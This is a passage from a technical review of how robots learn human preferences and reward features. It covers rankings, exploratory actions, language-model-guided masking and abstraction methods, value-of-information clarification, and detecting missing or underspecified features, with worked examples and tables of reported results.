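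The method measures the distance between two videos using *optimal transport*, which matches their frames so that the total difference between matched frames is as small as possible. It uses the same calculation for the reward, so it needs no separate reward network. The robot compares its own video with a demonstration the person likes, and each of its frames loses reward according to how much it differs from the frames it matches.

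An earlier version of this work, *What Matters to You?* (2023), defines alignment between a person and a robot by how well they agree on which of two videos is more like a third. Unlike the score ψ, this definition doesn't require numerical values for the person's representation. But inferring similarity from a ranking assumes that the second-best video resembles the best one more than the worst does, which may not hold. If the best video shows a robot holding a cup by its handle and moving slowly, a video with the same grip but a dangerous speed could rank last and still resemble the best one more than the second-best does.

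In simulation, a robot arm had to push two blocks to a goal together instead of one at a time. When the method learned from 150 rankings, the arm succeeded about 70 per cent of the time, roughly as often as with the true reward. None of the alternatives got much above 10 per cent. With 100, 50 and 25 rankings, the method's success rate was about 65, 58 and 45 per cent.

One alternative, a reward network trained on the same 150 rankings, failed. That comparison is not quite even, because the new method also used ten expert demonstrations to calculate its reward. Five other alternatives used the same demonstrations and frame matching, but with encoders that had not been adjusted using human rankings. Their failure is better evidence that the adjusted encoder made the difference. Attention maps support this conclusion, since the reward network's attention was on the arm and the background, while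 the adjusted encoder's was on the blocks and the goal.

The adjusted encoder also worked with other robots. In a simplified pushing game, it was adjusted using rankings of videos of a short stick, which had trouble keeping objects together and succeeded about 60 per cent of the time. A longer stick that learned from the same encoder succeeded about 80 per cent of the time.

Tian and colleagues then tried three tasks on a real robot arm: picking up a cup by its handle, picking up a bag of crisps by its edge, and placing a fork in a bowl without touching the prongs or dropping it. The arm had already learned each task from 100 demonstrations of mixed quality. A person ranked 20 sets of videos per task. The researchers used the resulting reward to generate 200 artificial rankings, then used those to retrain the arm's policy. The table shows the share of 15 trials in which the person approved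 of the robot's behaviour.

| Task | Before retraining | Adjusted encoder, 20 rankings | Reward network, 20 rankings | Reward network, 60 rankings | 100 rankings by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fork | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Crisps | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

One trial changes a score by about 0.07, so differences of 0.1 mean little. At 20 rankings, the gap between the adjusted encoder and the reward network is larger and appears in all three tasks.

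### Learning from what people try out

Similarity questions and rankings are extra work that a user has to finish before the robot does anything useful. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) looks for information in how people try out a new robot's behaviours, which they already do when setting it up.

Twenty-five people designed signals for Kuri, a small wheeled home robot that helped them find objects in a room. The signals showed, for example, that the robot was searching or had found the item. Each combined a video on a screen, a sound and a head movement, chosen from thousands of options. The interface showed summaries of up to 100 options at a time, and participants picked the ones they wanted to see on the real robot. On average, each person tried 73 behaviours, at about nine seconds each. Participants could also choose a favourite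 from three suggestions, which they did about 15 times, at 27 seconds per choice.

The method treats behaviours that a person tried as similar to each other and different from those the person ignored. It draws two behaviours from one group and one from the other, then trains an embedding with the same kind of loss as SIRL. Any single comparison is weak evidence, because people may try two sounds for opposite reasons or ignore a good option because they never scrolled down to it. The method relies on these errors averaging out over about 1,800 trials by 25 people.

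Dennler and colleagues tested the embeddings by having 42 new people rank sets of five behaviours, and judged the results by the four requirements from the 2024 review. They measured one requirement, simplicity, by how quickly a weighted sum of the embedding's entries came to match a person's preferences. They compared embeddings of five sizes for each of videos, sounds and head movements, and an embedding trained on exploratory actions was best in 13 of the 15 comparisons.

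That count covers three versions of the method against four alternatives. In 12 of the 13 wins, the best version also learned to reconstruct the behaviours, and the version that used only exploratory actions won the other. With a more flexible reward network instead of a weighted sum, a random embedding predicted preferences for head movements as well as the best learned ones did. The data therefore seem most useful as an addition to other training.

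Exploratory actions have further limits. All of Kuri's options were safe and completed the task, so the study was about people's preferences. People also need summaries they can scan quickly, which are harder to provide for arm movements than for pictures. Once owners know their robot well, they may stop exploring, which would end the supply of data.

### Choosing between named features and an unnamed vector

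None of these papers compares single features with a whole embedding on the same task, so a rule for choosing between them must be based mainly on what each method requires of people.

A robot should learn a feature separately when its owner can say what the feature is and show it changing. Nearness to a laptop meets both conditions, and ten traces take far less effort than hundreds of similarity answers. The case for this approach is strongest when the robot lacks one feature and computes the others accurately, because novices' traces improved the reward in that situation. If a relation either holds or doesn't, yes-or-no labels are a better fit, provided a simulator can represent the relation. Single features are also easier to check. After the FERL study, participants looked at a map of the values the robot had learned and could judge whether it was right.

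An unnamed vector makes more sense when people recognise what they like but can't break it down into separate features. For example, Kuri's head gestures for fear and excitement involve similar joint angles but mean very different things to an observer. The choice of question depends on how the robot will use the vector. Similarity questions suit a vector that has to serve many tasks and owners, especially if many people can share the work of answering. Rankings suit a camera-based robot learning a single task, because they focus the encoder on what one person wants from that task. If users are already browsing behaviours to customise the robot, recording what they try takes no extra effort from them.

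A robot could also combine the two. FERL adds a feature by appending one number to a list, and the other numbers don't need names. An owner could therefore use ten traces to add nearness to the laptop to a list already learned from other people's similarity answers.

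## Working out the relevant features from language

Traces, rankings and similarity questions take the owner's time. An owner who says "keep the coffee away from my laptop" names the relevant feature in a few seconds, without touching the robot. Since 2024, several research groups have used large language models to turn such remarks into features and to guess what the remarks leave out.

In these methods, people use words to say what matters in a task and demonstrations to show how to do it. "Bring me a fruit" specifies a kind of object, but it's hard to say in words how fast the arm should move or exactly where it should let go. One demonstration shows both, but it doesn't show whether the person wanted that particular orange, any orange or any fruit. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* takes the same approach to rewards, using language to choose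 the features and demonstrations to set their weights.

### Removing irrelevant objects from view

Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, developed a method called language-guided abstraction (LGA), which simplifies the robot's camera image before the robot learns anything. It has three steps:

1. Software finds the objects in the image and describes them in words, such as "orange" or "wooden bowl".
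2. A language model, GPT-4, reads the instruction and decides which types of object and which colours are relevant.
3. The robot sets the pixels of the relevant objects to one and all other pixels to zero.

The robot then learns a policy by imitation from these masked images. The policy never receives the instruction. Suppose it has learned from demonstrations with tomatoes and apples to fetch whatever the mask highlights. If somebody asks for "a fruit", the language model determines what counts as fruit, and the policy fetches what the mask highlights, as before.

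The researchers tested LGA on a simulated arm with 29 kinds of object and 81 colours and textures. The 13 tasks included picking up "something to drink water out of" and sweeping a block without touching a pan. LGA succeeded more often than ordinary imitation at every number of demonstrations tested, from 10 to 50 per task. It also did better when objects changed colour or a distracting object appeared.

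Eighteen people also typed the relevant objects and colours for each task by hand, in place of the language model. Their lists led to policies about as good as LGA's, but writing them took significantly longer, even compared with checking and editing the language model's list.

The simulator supplied perfect outlines and names for all objects. On Spot, a real four-legged robot, one demonstration was enough for each of two tasks. Most failures occurred because the software described an object badly. LGA also works only for things that software can outline and people can name. A mask can highlight the mug and the laptop, but it can't represent the distance between them or the tilt of the mug.

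Researchers have since applied masking to vision-language-action models. *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (2026) uses the instruction to decide which objects to paint over before the image reaches the policy. The policy needs no retraining. *PEEK* (2025) found that masks alone were not enough when the meaning of the task varied, so its model also draws a path for the robot to follow.

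### Preferences that the instruction leaves out

Given the instruction "throw away the can", LGA keeps the can and the bin and blanks out everything else, including a laptop on the floor. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to find preferences the person has not mentioned. This version, PLGA, looks for pairs of demonstrations in which the person behaved differently for no reason given in the instruction.

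In one demonstration, for example, the person steers the robot straight across a shirt on the floor. In another, the person steers it around a drill in the same place. LGA reduces both scenes to the same can and bin, so an unstated preference must explain the different paths. PLGA gives GPT-4 descriptions of the two scenes and prompts it for preferences that could have caused the change. GPT-4 returns a list of preferences, such as "avoid electronics", with a probability for each.

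If no entry stands out, the robot asks the person. It measures this by the entropy of the probabilities,

H = −Σ p log p,

which is 0 when one explanation has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. The researchers set the threshold for asking at 1.0. With natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.64, so the robot would accept the first explanation. Four equally likely explanations give 1.39, so it would ask.

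The evidence for guessing without asking is modest. In nine simulated scenarios with common preferences, such as choosing ripe tomatoes or sweeping food around a hot stove, PLGA tended to do better than LGA and ordinary imitation. The difference was significant in only four scenarios, and each test used just five situations.

Asking worked better for personal preferences. Twelve people described theirs in scenarios that involved, for instance, a favourite food. GPT-4's probabilities were appropriately more spread out than in the earlier scenarios. Policies that used people's answers did significantly better than LGA's, and participants found writing a sentence much less frustrating than correcting a list of features.

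After seeing a person avoid a drill, the Spot robot also avoided a laptop, which had not appeared in any demonstration. It walked across a pair of trousers, as intended. The generalisation is impressive, but it depends on GPT-4 having guessed correctly why the person avoided the drill. If the reason was that the drill was sharp, the robot would still go around laptops but would step on scissors.

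### Naming a missing feature

PLGA uses the fact that a person's movement changed, but not how it changed. A third method, ALGAE, gives the language model the movements themselves. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts with a reward whose only feature is the distance to the goal. The robot fits that feature's weight to the demonstrations, then plans the best movement under this reward. That movement might take the mug straight over the laptop.

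GPT-4o then receives the robot's movement, the person's movement and a description of the scene. It names one feature that explains the difference between the movements, such as the horizontal distance to the laptop, and writes code to compute it. The robot adds this feature to its list, refits all the weights by inverse reinforcement learning and plans a new movement. It repeats this until its movement matches the demonstration closely enough. A person can read the resulting list of features, which includes distances and angles.

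The table gives results for a simulated arm carrying coffee to new goals, with one feature missing at the start. The scores are normalised rewards, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| Missing feature | ALGAE | Language model lists features | Language model writes whole reward | Raw state | Random trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to laptop | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Height above table | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
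| Cup orientation | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Distance to person | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

Learning from all 97 numbers in the raw state was hardly better than choosing a trajectory at random. In the second and third columns of scores, the language model was shown no movements and tended to propose many irrelevant features. Comparing two movements kept the list short. ALGAE's advantage is clearest for the laptop. For the distance to a person, a language model that wrote the whole reward did as well as ALGAE. The averages come from only three runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

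The test also made the guessing fairly easy. The only objects in the description were a person, a laptop and the tabletop, and the prompt mentioned that the cup was fragile and might slip. The experiment used the true features to compare movements and decide when to stop, but no real robot has access to them. Peng and colleagues suggest that a person could decide instead.

### Teaching a reward what to ignore

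*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) combines language and demonstrations in another way. The robot keeps the raw state as its input, and a language model lists the parts of that state that the reward should ignore.

The robot hands over a mug near a table, a laptop and a person. Its state has 19 numbers: three for the gripper's position, nine for its rotation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table. A single network computes the reward r(s | ℓ) of a state s given an instruction ℓ. A separate, pretrained model turns the instruction into numbers that rescale and shift each part of the state before the state enters the network. The same network can therefore compute rewards for many preferences, including new ones.

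For every instruction, GPT-4o produces a *relevance mask*, a list of 19 ones and zeros marking which parts of the state matter. A good mask for "stay away from the laptop" has ones for the positions of the gripper and the laptop and zeros for everything else. During training, the robot takes each part with a zero, adds a random number between 0 and 1 to it, and checks whether the reward changes. The masking loss adds up these changes:

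L_mask = Σ_s Σ_j (1 − m_j) · |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|.

Here m_j is the mask's entry for part j, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state with noise added to part j alone. Parts marked 1 contribute nothing. Training minimises

L_IRL + λ · L_mask,

where L_IRL measures how poorly the reward explains the demonstrations, under the usual noisily rational model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The earlier example of a laptop that always stands at the table's edge shows what the penalty adds. Two rewards, "avoid the laptop" and "avoid the edge", explained the demonstrations equally well. Suppose for simplicity that the state consists of two numbers, proximity to the laptop and proximity to the edge, and that each reward puts a weight of −5 on one of them. The owner says "stay away from the laptop", so the mask is (1, 0). Noise that shifts the second number by 0.5 on average changes the "avoid the edge" reward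 by 2.5 on average and leaves the "avoid the laptop" reward unchanged. The total loss is now lower for the right reward, although the demonstrations are the same.

### Why not simply delete the irrelevant parts?

A more obvious way to use a mask is to set the irrelevant parts of the state to zero. Hwang and colleagues tried this too. With perfect masks, it outperformed a network given the same instructions and demonstrations but no masks. With GPT-4o's masks, it did poorly, especially with more demonstrations.

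If a mask wrongly marks the laptop's position as irrelevant, zeroing removes the position from the input, so the network can't learn to avoid the laptop under that instruction, however many demonstrations it sees. The masking loss keeps the position in the input and only penalizes the network for using it. If the demonstrations can't be explained without the laptop, L_IRL favors using its position and may outweigh the penalty. MIT CLEAR Lab's *Masked IRL* also explains that the trained network needs no mask when it receives a new instruction.

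The simulated tests used five features: the distances to the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the orientation of the mug. For each feature, a simulated person could want more, want less or not care. That makes 3⁵ = 243 combinations, or 242 without the one in which nothing matters. The researchers trained the network on 40 of these preferences and fine-tuned it on 30 others. They then measured how often the learned reward scored the better of two new trajectories higher.

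Masked IRL matched the network without masks or beat it by up to 15 per cent, both for preferences with few relevant features and for those with many. The network without masks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to reach comparable accuracy. GPT-4o had an instruction that described the preference. It could not have succeeded merely by knowing what most people want, because some of the 242 preferences were odd, such as wanting the mug close to the laptop.

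### Clarifying "stay away"

People often give incomplete instructions. "Stay away" lacks an object, and "table" could mean close to the table or far from it. Masked IRL clarifies such instructions before it makes the mask. It does this by giving GPT-5 the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and prompting it to explain why the person didn't take the shortest path.

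Suppose the shortest path passes 5 centimetres from the laptop and 60 from the person, while the demonstration passes 35 centimetres from the laptop and 50 from the person. The detour moved the mug away from the laptop and slightly towards the person, so "stay away" must refer to the laptop. If the detour had increased both distances, the demonstration would fit either meaning, so GPT-5 could return both and the robot would train on both.

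Hwang and colleagues tested this on six simple preferences, for being close to or far from the table, the laptop or the person. GPT-5's answers included the right meaning 76.4 per cent of the time. A random guess would be right about 42 per cent of the time, because it has a one in three chance when the object is missing and a one in two chance when the direction is missing.

The researchers then compared the precision, recall and F1 of the masks that GPT-4o made from ambiguous, clarified and clear instructions. Precision is the share of parts marked relevant that really were relevant. Recall is the share of relevant parts that the mask included. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

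| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Clarified | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Clear | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

Clarification helped GPT-4o exclude irrelevant parts, but not find more of the relevant ones. Recall fell slightly, but chance could explain the drop. With clear instructions, the masks included every relevant part, so the trouble with zeroing in the main experiment probably came from harder cases that these six preferences did not cover, such as preferences about the mug's orientation or about several features at once.

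On new preferences, Masked IRL with clarified instructions had a 21.4 per cent higher success rate at picking the better trajectory than the network without masks had with ambiguous instructions. That figure combines the benefits of clarification and masking. The method needs a demonstration to clarify an instruction, so it can't clarify "stay away" if the owner hasn't shown the robot anything.

### Results on a real arm, and with ordinary speech

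Two experts guided the physical robot's arm through 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. The researchers then gave the robot new preferences without further training and had it choose the best trajectory from a fixed set. They measured *regret*, the difference in true reward between the best trajectory in the set and the one the robot chose. Compared with the network without masks, Masked IRL reduced average regret by 59.4 per cent with perfect masks and by 44.8 per cent with masks from GPT-4o. Mistakes in GPT-4o's masks therefore made regret about a third higher than it was with perfect masks.

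In one example, the robot was told to stay close to the table surface and away from the person's face. MIT CLEAR Lab reports that the network without masks often failed to do both at once, while Masked IRL did both and kept the cup upright. The robot also wiped a table and handed over a bag of crisps, according to MIT AeroAstro's *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details*.

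The instructions in the simulated tests closely followed the robot's own list of features, but people don't usually talk that way. In *QuickLAP*, Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 15 non-experts correct a simulated car by steering and speaking at the same time. A language model turned each remark into a relevance mask, a suggested change to the weights and a confidence score. The system relied more on the steering when the confidence was lower.

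In simulation, using the language model's suggestions alone worked almost as well as combining them with the steering. With real drivers, the combination was significantly more accurate. The drivers often said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any one feature. This supports the division of labour between words and movements, but suggests that Masked IRL would be less accurate if owners used their own words.

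### When the owner isn't like most people

When the owner hasn't mentioned a feature, the language model relies on what people usually care about, which it has learned from text. A particular owner may care about different things. In the ALGAE paper, Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only when the language model's predictions match the desired behaviour. The PLGA paper notes that text from the internet is not a representative sample of human preferences.

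Different language models may also make the same guess. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compared the answers of 21 language models with people's preferences. Those preferences varied widely within each country, but the models' answers mostly reflected one set of values. The study covered only text, but Forsey-Smerek and colleagues found that people also differed in how they wanted a robot to handle sharp utensils.

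Most of the experiments could not have exposed this weakness because the researchers chose hidden preferences that a language model was likely to guess, such as keeping coffee away from laptops. A fairer test would include owners who don't mind coffee near the laptop but do mind it near a stack of old letters.

Masked IRL relies less on such guesses, because the owner says what matters. But it does poorly when the owner forgets to mention something. Suppose the owner says "stay away from the laptop" and also keeps the mug level in every demonstration to avoid spills on the floor. The mask marks the mug's rotation as irrelevant, and the masking loss then trains the reward to ignore tilt. Without a mask, the robot might have learned from the demonstrations that tilt matters.

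Clarification in Masked IRL doesn't recover a preference the person never mentions, because the published prompt tells GPT-5 to keep the wording of the original command and return one or two completed versions of it. GPT-5 can work out what "stay away" refers to, but it isn't meant to add a separate wish. MIT AeroAstro suggests that Masked IRL can help when a person asks for a snack and doesn't think to mention the laptop, but a step like ALGAE's, which looks for any feature that explains the movement, would be better suited to that case.

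### When the robot should still ask

A robot that asks only when the language model is unsure, as PLGA does, can miss cases where the model is confident but wrong. In the clarification test, the prompt allowed GPT-5 to give one or two answers. It gave 1.12 on average, so it can have given two in only about 12 per cent of cases, yet it was wrong in 23.6 per cent. Even if it was wrong every time it gave two answers, nearly half of its mistakes came with a single answer, and a robot that asked only when it received two would have missed them.

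Another problem with PLGA's threshold is that the robot doesn't ask when there are just two explanations and GPT-4 rates them equally likely, because the entropy is only 0.69. (With base-2 logarithms, it would be exactly 1.0.) Entropy also doesn't measure how harmful a mistake would be.

Suppose the robot's penalty is 1 for a needless detour, 20 for carrying coffee over a laptop whose owner minds, and 0.5 for asking a question. If the robot is 90 per cent sure that the owner minds, it should take the detour without asking, because the expected penalty is 0.1 and an answer could reduce it by no more than that. If it is 90 per cent sure that the owner doesn't mind, the detour is still better than crossing the laptop, with an expected penalty of 0.9 rather than 2. But a reliable answer would avoid that 0.9, so the robot should ask, even though the entropy is the same as in the first case.

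Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that makes this kind of calculation. It uses a language model to estimate what the user might want, how they would answer a question and how much the answer would improve its actions. On simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did somewhat better than an assistant that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when given more time to reason, so more reasoning doesn't by itself make a robot ask when it should.

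The same researchers found that asking often brings no benefit when the user can easily correct the assistant afterwards. A robot that puts a cup on the wrong shelf can wait for the owner to correct it, but if it carries coffee over a keyboard, the correction may come after the spill.

The robot's question should depend on why it is unsure. *Vision* (2026) proposes that an assistant should ask what the user usually prefers when its prediction is based mainly on what people in general want. If it knows the preference but the situation is unclear, it should ask about the situation. For the coffee robot, the first question might be "Do you mind if I carry drinks over your laptop?" and the second "Is this mug full?"

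The first question is a feature query like those that Cakmak and Thomaz tested, except that the language model picked the feature. The owner answers it only once, and the robot can then rely on a fact about the owner instead of a guess about people in general. The question is worth asking before the robot first carries a full mug past the laptop, even if the language model's confidence in the answer seems high.

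## Detecting that a feature is missing or was not taught

Suppose a robot's only feature is the height of its gripper above the table. As it carries a mug towards a laptop, the owner pushes the arm sideways and accidentally lowers it slightly. If the robot learns from every correction, it will conclude that the owner wants the mug carried lower, since it registers only the change in height. It also can't ask about the laptop, because it has no feature that represents it.

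*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) proposed that the robot should first judge whether its features explain the push. The test assumes that people don't waste effort. An owner who wanted the mug lower would have pushed down, so a mostly sideways push was probably meant to correct something else.

### How well a push fits the robot's features

Bobu and colleagues estimate β, the factor in the noisily rational model, from each push rather than fixing it in advance, and treat a low value as a warning that a feature may be missing. In the model, β = 0 means the person chooses at random, and a push about something the robot doesn't represent looks almost random in terms of the features it does have.

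The robot works out how the push would change its planned path and the feature totals along that path. It then searches for the smallest push that would have produced the same totals. If u is the actual push and u* the smallest one, the estimate is

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where ‖u‖² is the squared strength of the push, k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ reflects how much people mind the effort.

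Suppose a person can push the arm only down or sideways, λ is 1, and only the downward part of a push affects height. If they push 3 units down and 0.5 sideways, the squared strength is 9.25. The smallest push with the same effect on height has a squared strength of 9, so β̂ is 4. If they push 0.5 units down and 3 sideways, the squared strength is still 9.25, but the smallest push with the same effect on height has a squared strength of only 0.25, so β̂ is about 0.11.

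To find out which values count as low, the researchers recorded pushes for which they knew whether the robot had the relevant feature. From these recordings, the robot can estimate the probability p that its features explain a new push. It then scales the usual update by p:

θ ← θ + α · p · (Φ(τ_H) − Φ(τ)).

This update is the same as FERL's when p is 1, and the robot ignores the push when p is 0. People often change several features by accident, so the robot estimates a separate β̂ for each one.

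For the recordings, 12 people pushed a real arm to correct its height, its distance from them or the angle of a cup. The researchers varied which of these features the robot had when it analysed the pushes. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the feature the person meant to correct, and close to zero when it didn't. Pushes meant to correct a missing feature still changed the known features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have reached false conclusions.

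A user study with 12 participants then tested the method while the robot was learning. In two tasks the arm carried a cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. In each pair, the robot had the feature participants were correcting in one task and lacked it in the other. When the feature was missing, estimating β brought the robot's path significantly closer to the desired one than trusting every push did. The two methods did not differ significantly when the robot had the feature.

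Participants also noticed less unintended learning, but they didn't rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because a robot that ignores a push meant to correct the cup's angle keeps the height right but leaves the angle uncorrected. Someone still has to teach it the angle feature, for instance with feature traces.

The study's conditions were also easier than those in a home. The objects stayed in the same places, participants saw the desired path beforehand, and the researchers had already collected pushes to calibrate the method. The researchers had no automatic way to do this calibration, which affects how much the robot learns from a given β̂.

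### Demonstrations that no weights can explain

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to whole demonstrations. The robot can analyse these afterwards, so it has time to infer the reward weights θ and the factor β together. It considers 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and updates the probability of each of the 171 combinations after every demonstration. All the weight vectors have length 1. Otherwise, doubling the weights and halving β would give the same predictions, so a low β would mean nothing.

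A small example shows why a missing feature leads to a low β. Suppose the robot knows about path length and nearness to the laptop, and assumes that people dislike both or don't care. It can choose among three routes:

| Route | Length | Nearness to laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Straight over the laptop | 1 | 4 |
| Around the laptop | 2 | 0 |
| Over the laptop, but far from the owner | 3 | 4 |

The owner demonstrates the last route to keep hot coffee away from their own body. At β = 1, the probability of this choice is 9 per cent if only length matters and 2 per cent if only nearness to the laptop matters, with a weight of −1 in each case. At β = 0, every route has a probability of 33 per cent. No mixture of the two weights makes the owner's choice more likely than that, because the route is no better than either of the others on length or nearness to the laptop. The robot's best explanation is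 therefore that the owner chose at random.

The robot raises a warning when the most probable β is below a threshold for every set of weights. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with a person could then stop and ask, while one carrying out its own task could discard the input and carry on, or learn from it in proportion to its confidence.

In a test of the method, 12 people guided a real robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, height above the table and distance to the laptop.

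| What people demonstrated | Did the robot have the feature? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | Yes | Correct weights with high confidence in 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep away from the person's body | No | Low confidence for all weights |
| The same, from another starting position | No | High confidence in the laptop for some demonstrations, low confidence for others |
| Keep close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, correct from all 12 |

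The third test exposed the method's main weakness. From the new starting position, some paths that avoided the person also stayed well away from the laptop. The robot was confident that these people cared about the laptop, but they were thinking about their clothes. With all 12 demonstrations, it was less confident than in the first test, because the others had ignored the laptop.

In the last test, the robot's definition of the feature did not match how people move. The definition added up the height at every point along the path, so the best path went straight down to the table and stayed there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so the robot treated a natural movement as a noisy attempt at the best path.

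### Networks that disagree

A robot that learns with neural networks can also get a warning by training several networks on the same data and comparing their predictions. If the predictions differ widely, the situation is probably unlike anything in the training data. For example, five networks might all rate a gripper position near the laptop's usual place between 0.80 and 0.83, but give ratings from 0.2 to 0.9 when the laptop is in a far corner.

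*Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023), an earlier version of the 2024 review, lists such disagreement and Bayesian confidence as the two main approaches to detecting misalignment. Disagreement can warn the robot before it moves, without a person having to push it. But it shows only that a situation is unfamiliar, and the owner may not care about what is new. The networks can also agree when a feature is missing. If none of them receives the laptop's position as an input, moving the laptop doesn't change their predictions, so it can't make them disagree.

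### Three ways to misread the evidence

Warnings of both kinds can be wrong or fail to appear. Bobu and Peng describe three confusions that make detection difficult.

Noise in a person's corrections can look like a missing feature. A clumsy or hurried push wastes effort, and a push about a feature the robot doesn't know appears to waste effort too. Collecting more data would average out the noise, but a robot that is carrying coffee when somebody pushes it may have only that one push to learn from. A low β can also mean that the noisily rational model describes this person badly. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a poor model of the person from a missing feature.

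Feature confusion occurs when a flexible representation explains input that it should not. This happened when people kept the robot away from their own bodies and it inferred that they were keeping it away from the laptop. More expressive representations make the problem worse, because a network that can fit almost any reward can usually find one that fits a single demonstration. Only varied input can rule out the wrong explanations. A robot that learns a reward from raw data may therefore be the least likely to detect that it has misinterpreted the input.

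Finally, the robot may have the right feature but have learned it badly. Its confidence is low, as it is when a feature is missing, but teaching a new feature would be a mistake. The robot would end up with two versions of the same feature, such as distance to the laptop, and near-duplicates make spurious correlations more likely.

### Checking whether a feature should move with an object

*Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for detecting when a feature that worked during training fails after an object moves. The robot learns each feature as a function of its own position and the positions of all the objects, so the function doesn't specify which object the feature concerns. Suppose a vase stood on a laptop during training and only the laptop has moved since. The region to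 avoid could now be around the laptop's new position or around the vase, which is still in the old one.

The robot uses the owner's next correction to find out:

1. It measures how far the laptop has moved.
2. When a push near the laptop's new place has a low β̂, the robot shifts both its planned path and the corrected path back to where the laptop used to be.
3. It calculates a new confidence for each feature, as if the push had happened there.
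4. If a feature now explains the push, the robot makes that feature move with the laptop. If none does, it asks the person to teach a new one.

In the simulated example, the robot had one feature for the laptop and one for a vase, each penalizing closeness to its object. Near the laptop's new position, the planned and corrected paths both scored zero on both features, so neither feature could explain the correction. When the robot shifted the paths back to the laptop's old position, the laptop penalty was 20.13 for the planned path and 18.6 for the corrected one, while the vase penalty was still zero for both. The robot inferred that the laptop feature should have moved with the laptop. It then calculated the feature's values for the new layout from the old ones, so the owner didn't have to teach the feature again.

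The same procedure could extend a feature to a new object, though Lourenço and colleagues describe this use without testing it. If the owner pushes the arm away from a phone, the robot can test whether any existing feature would explain the push if the phone replaced the laptop. If the laptop feature does, the robot adds a copy of it for the phone. This would repair a feature that covers laptops but should also cover other electronics.

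The evidence is one worked example on a simulated arm, with no user study and no error rates. The method assumes that each correction concerns one feature, and somebody has to set the threshold for high confidence. If the owner pushed the arm away from a stack of letters beside the moved laptop, the method could wrongly attribute the push to the laptop, because the shifted laptop feature might explain it too. The researchers leave to future work the features that were wrong from the start because of too little training data.

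### Features that the demonstrations neglect

A robot can also have an accurate feature for the laptop and still learn the wrong weight for it. Guiding an arm while keeping the mug upright, low and away from people takes concentration, so an owner who cares about the laptop may still move the mug past it at a different distance each time. Standard inverse reinforcement learning treats such variation as evidence that the owner doesn't care about the laptop.

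In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) call such a feature *underspecified* and present a method for finding it, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ). Instead of one β for the whole demonstration, they use one for each feature:

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ β_i θ_i Φ_i(τ)).

Here θ_i is how much the person cares about feature i, and β_i is how consistently the demonstrations reflect it. The probability depends only on the product of the two. No statistical method can therefore use these demonstrations alone to distinguish an owner who cares a lot about the laptop (θ_i = −5) but paid no attention to it while demonstrating (β_i = 0) from one who doesn't care (θ_i = 0). The robot can still detect that the demonstrations are ambiguous about this feature.

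ASQ uses the variance of each feature across demonstrations as its signal. The more a feature varies, the less likely the person was controlling it. For example, if three demonstrations pass the laptop at 29, 30 and 31 centimetres, the variance is 1, but at 10, 30 and 50 centimetres it is 400.

What counts as a high variance differs between features, so the robot needs *reference distributions*. Merker and colleagues simulated people who attended to every possible combination of features. For each combination, they generated 20 demonstrations, drew ten at random and calculated each feature's variance, repeating the draw 500 times. This gave two distributions per feature, one for when the simulated person attended to it and one for when they didn't.

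Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.3 that the owner neglected the distance to the laptop. It then finds a variance that is ten times as likely if the owner did neglect it. By Bayes' rule, the probability becomes

(0.3 × 10) / (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1) = 3 / 3.7 ≈ 0.81.

If the variance were only twice as likely, the result would be 0.46, and the robot would assume that the owner had attended to the laptop.

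With several features, ASQ multiplies the likelihoods and picks the most probable set of neglected features. Four features give 16 possible sets, eight give 256 and 20 give more than a million. A language model, GPT-5.2, therefore first removes features that a typical person would not consider necessary for the task. This keeps the robot from asking about the distance to an apple just because that distance varied, but it also removes any feature that matters to the owner but wouldn't to a typical person.

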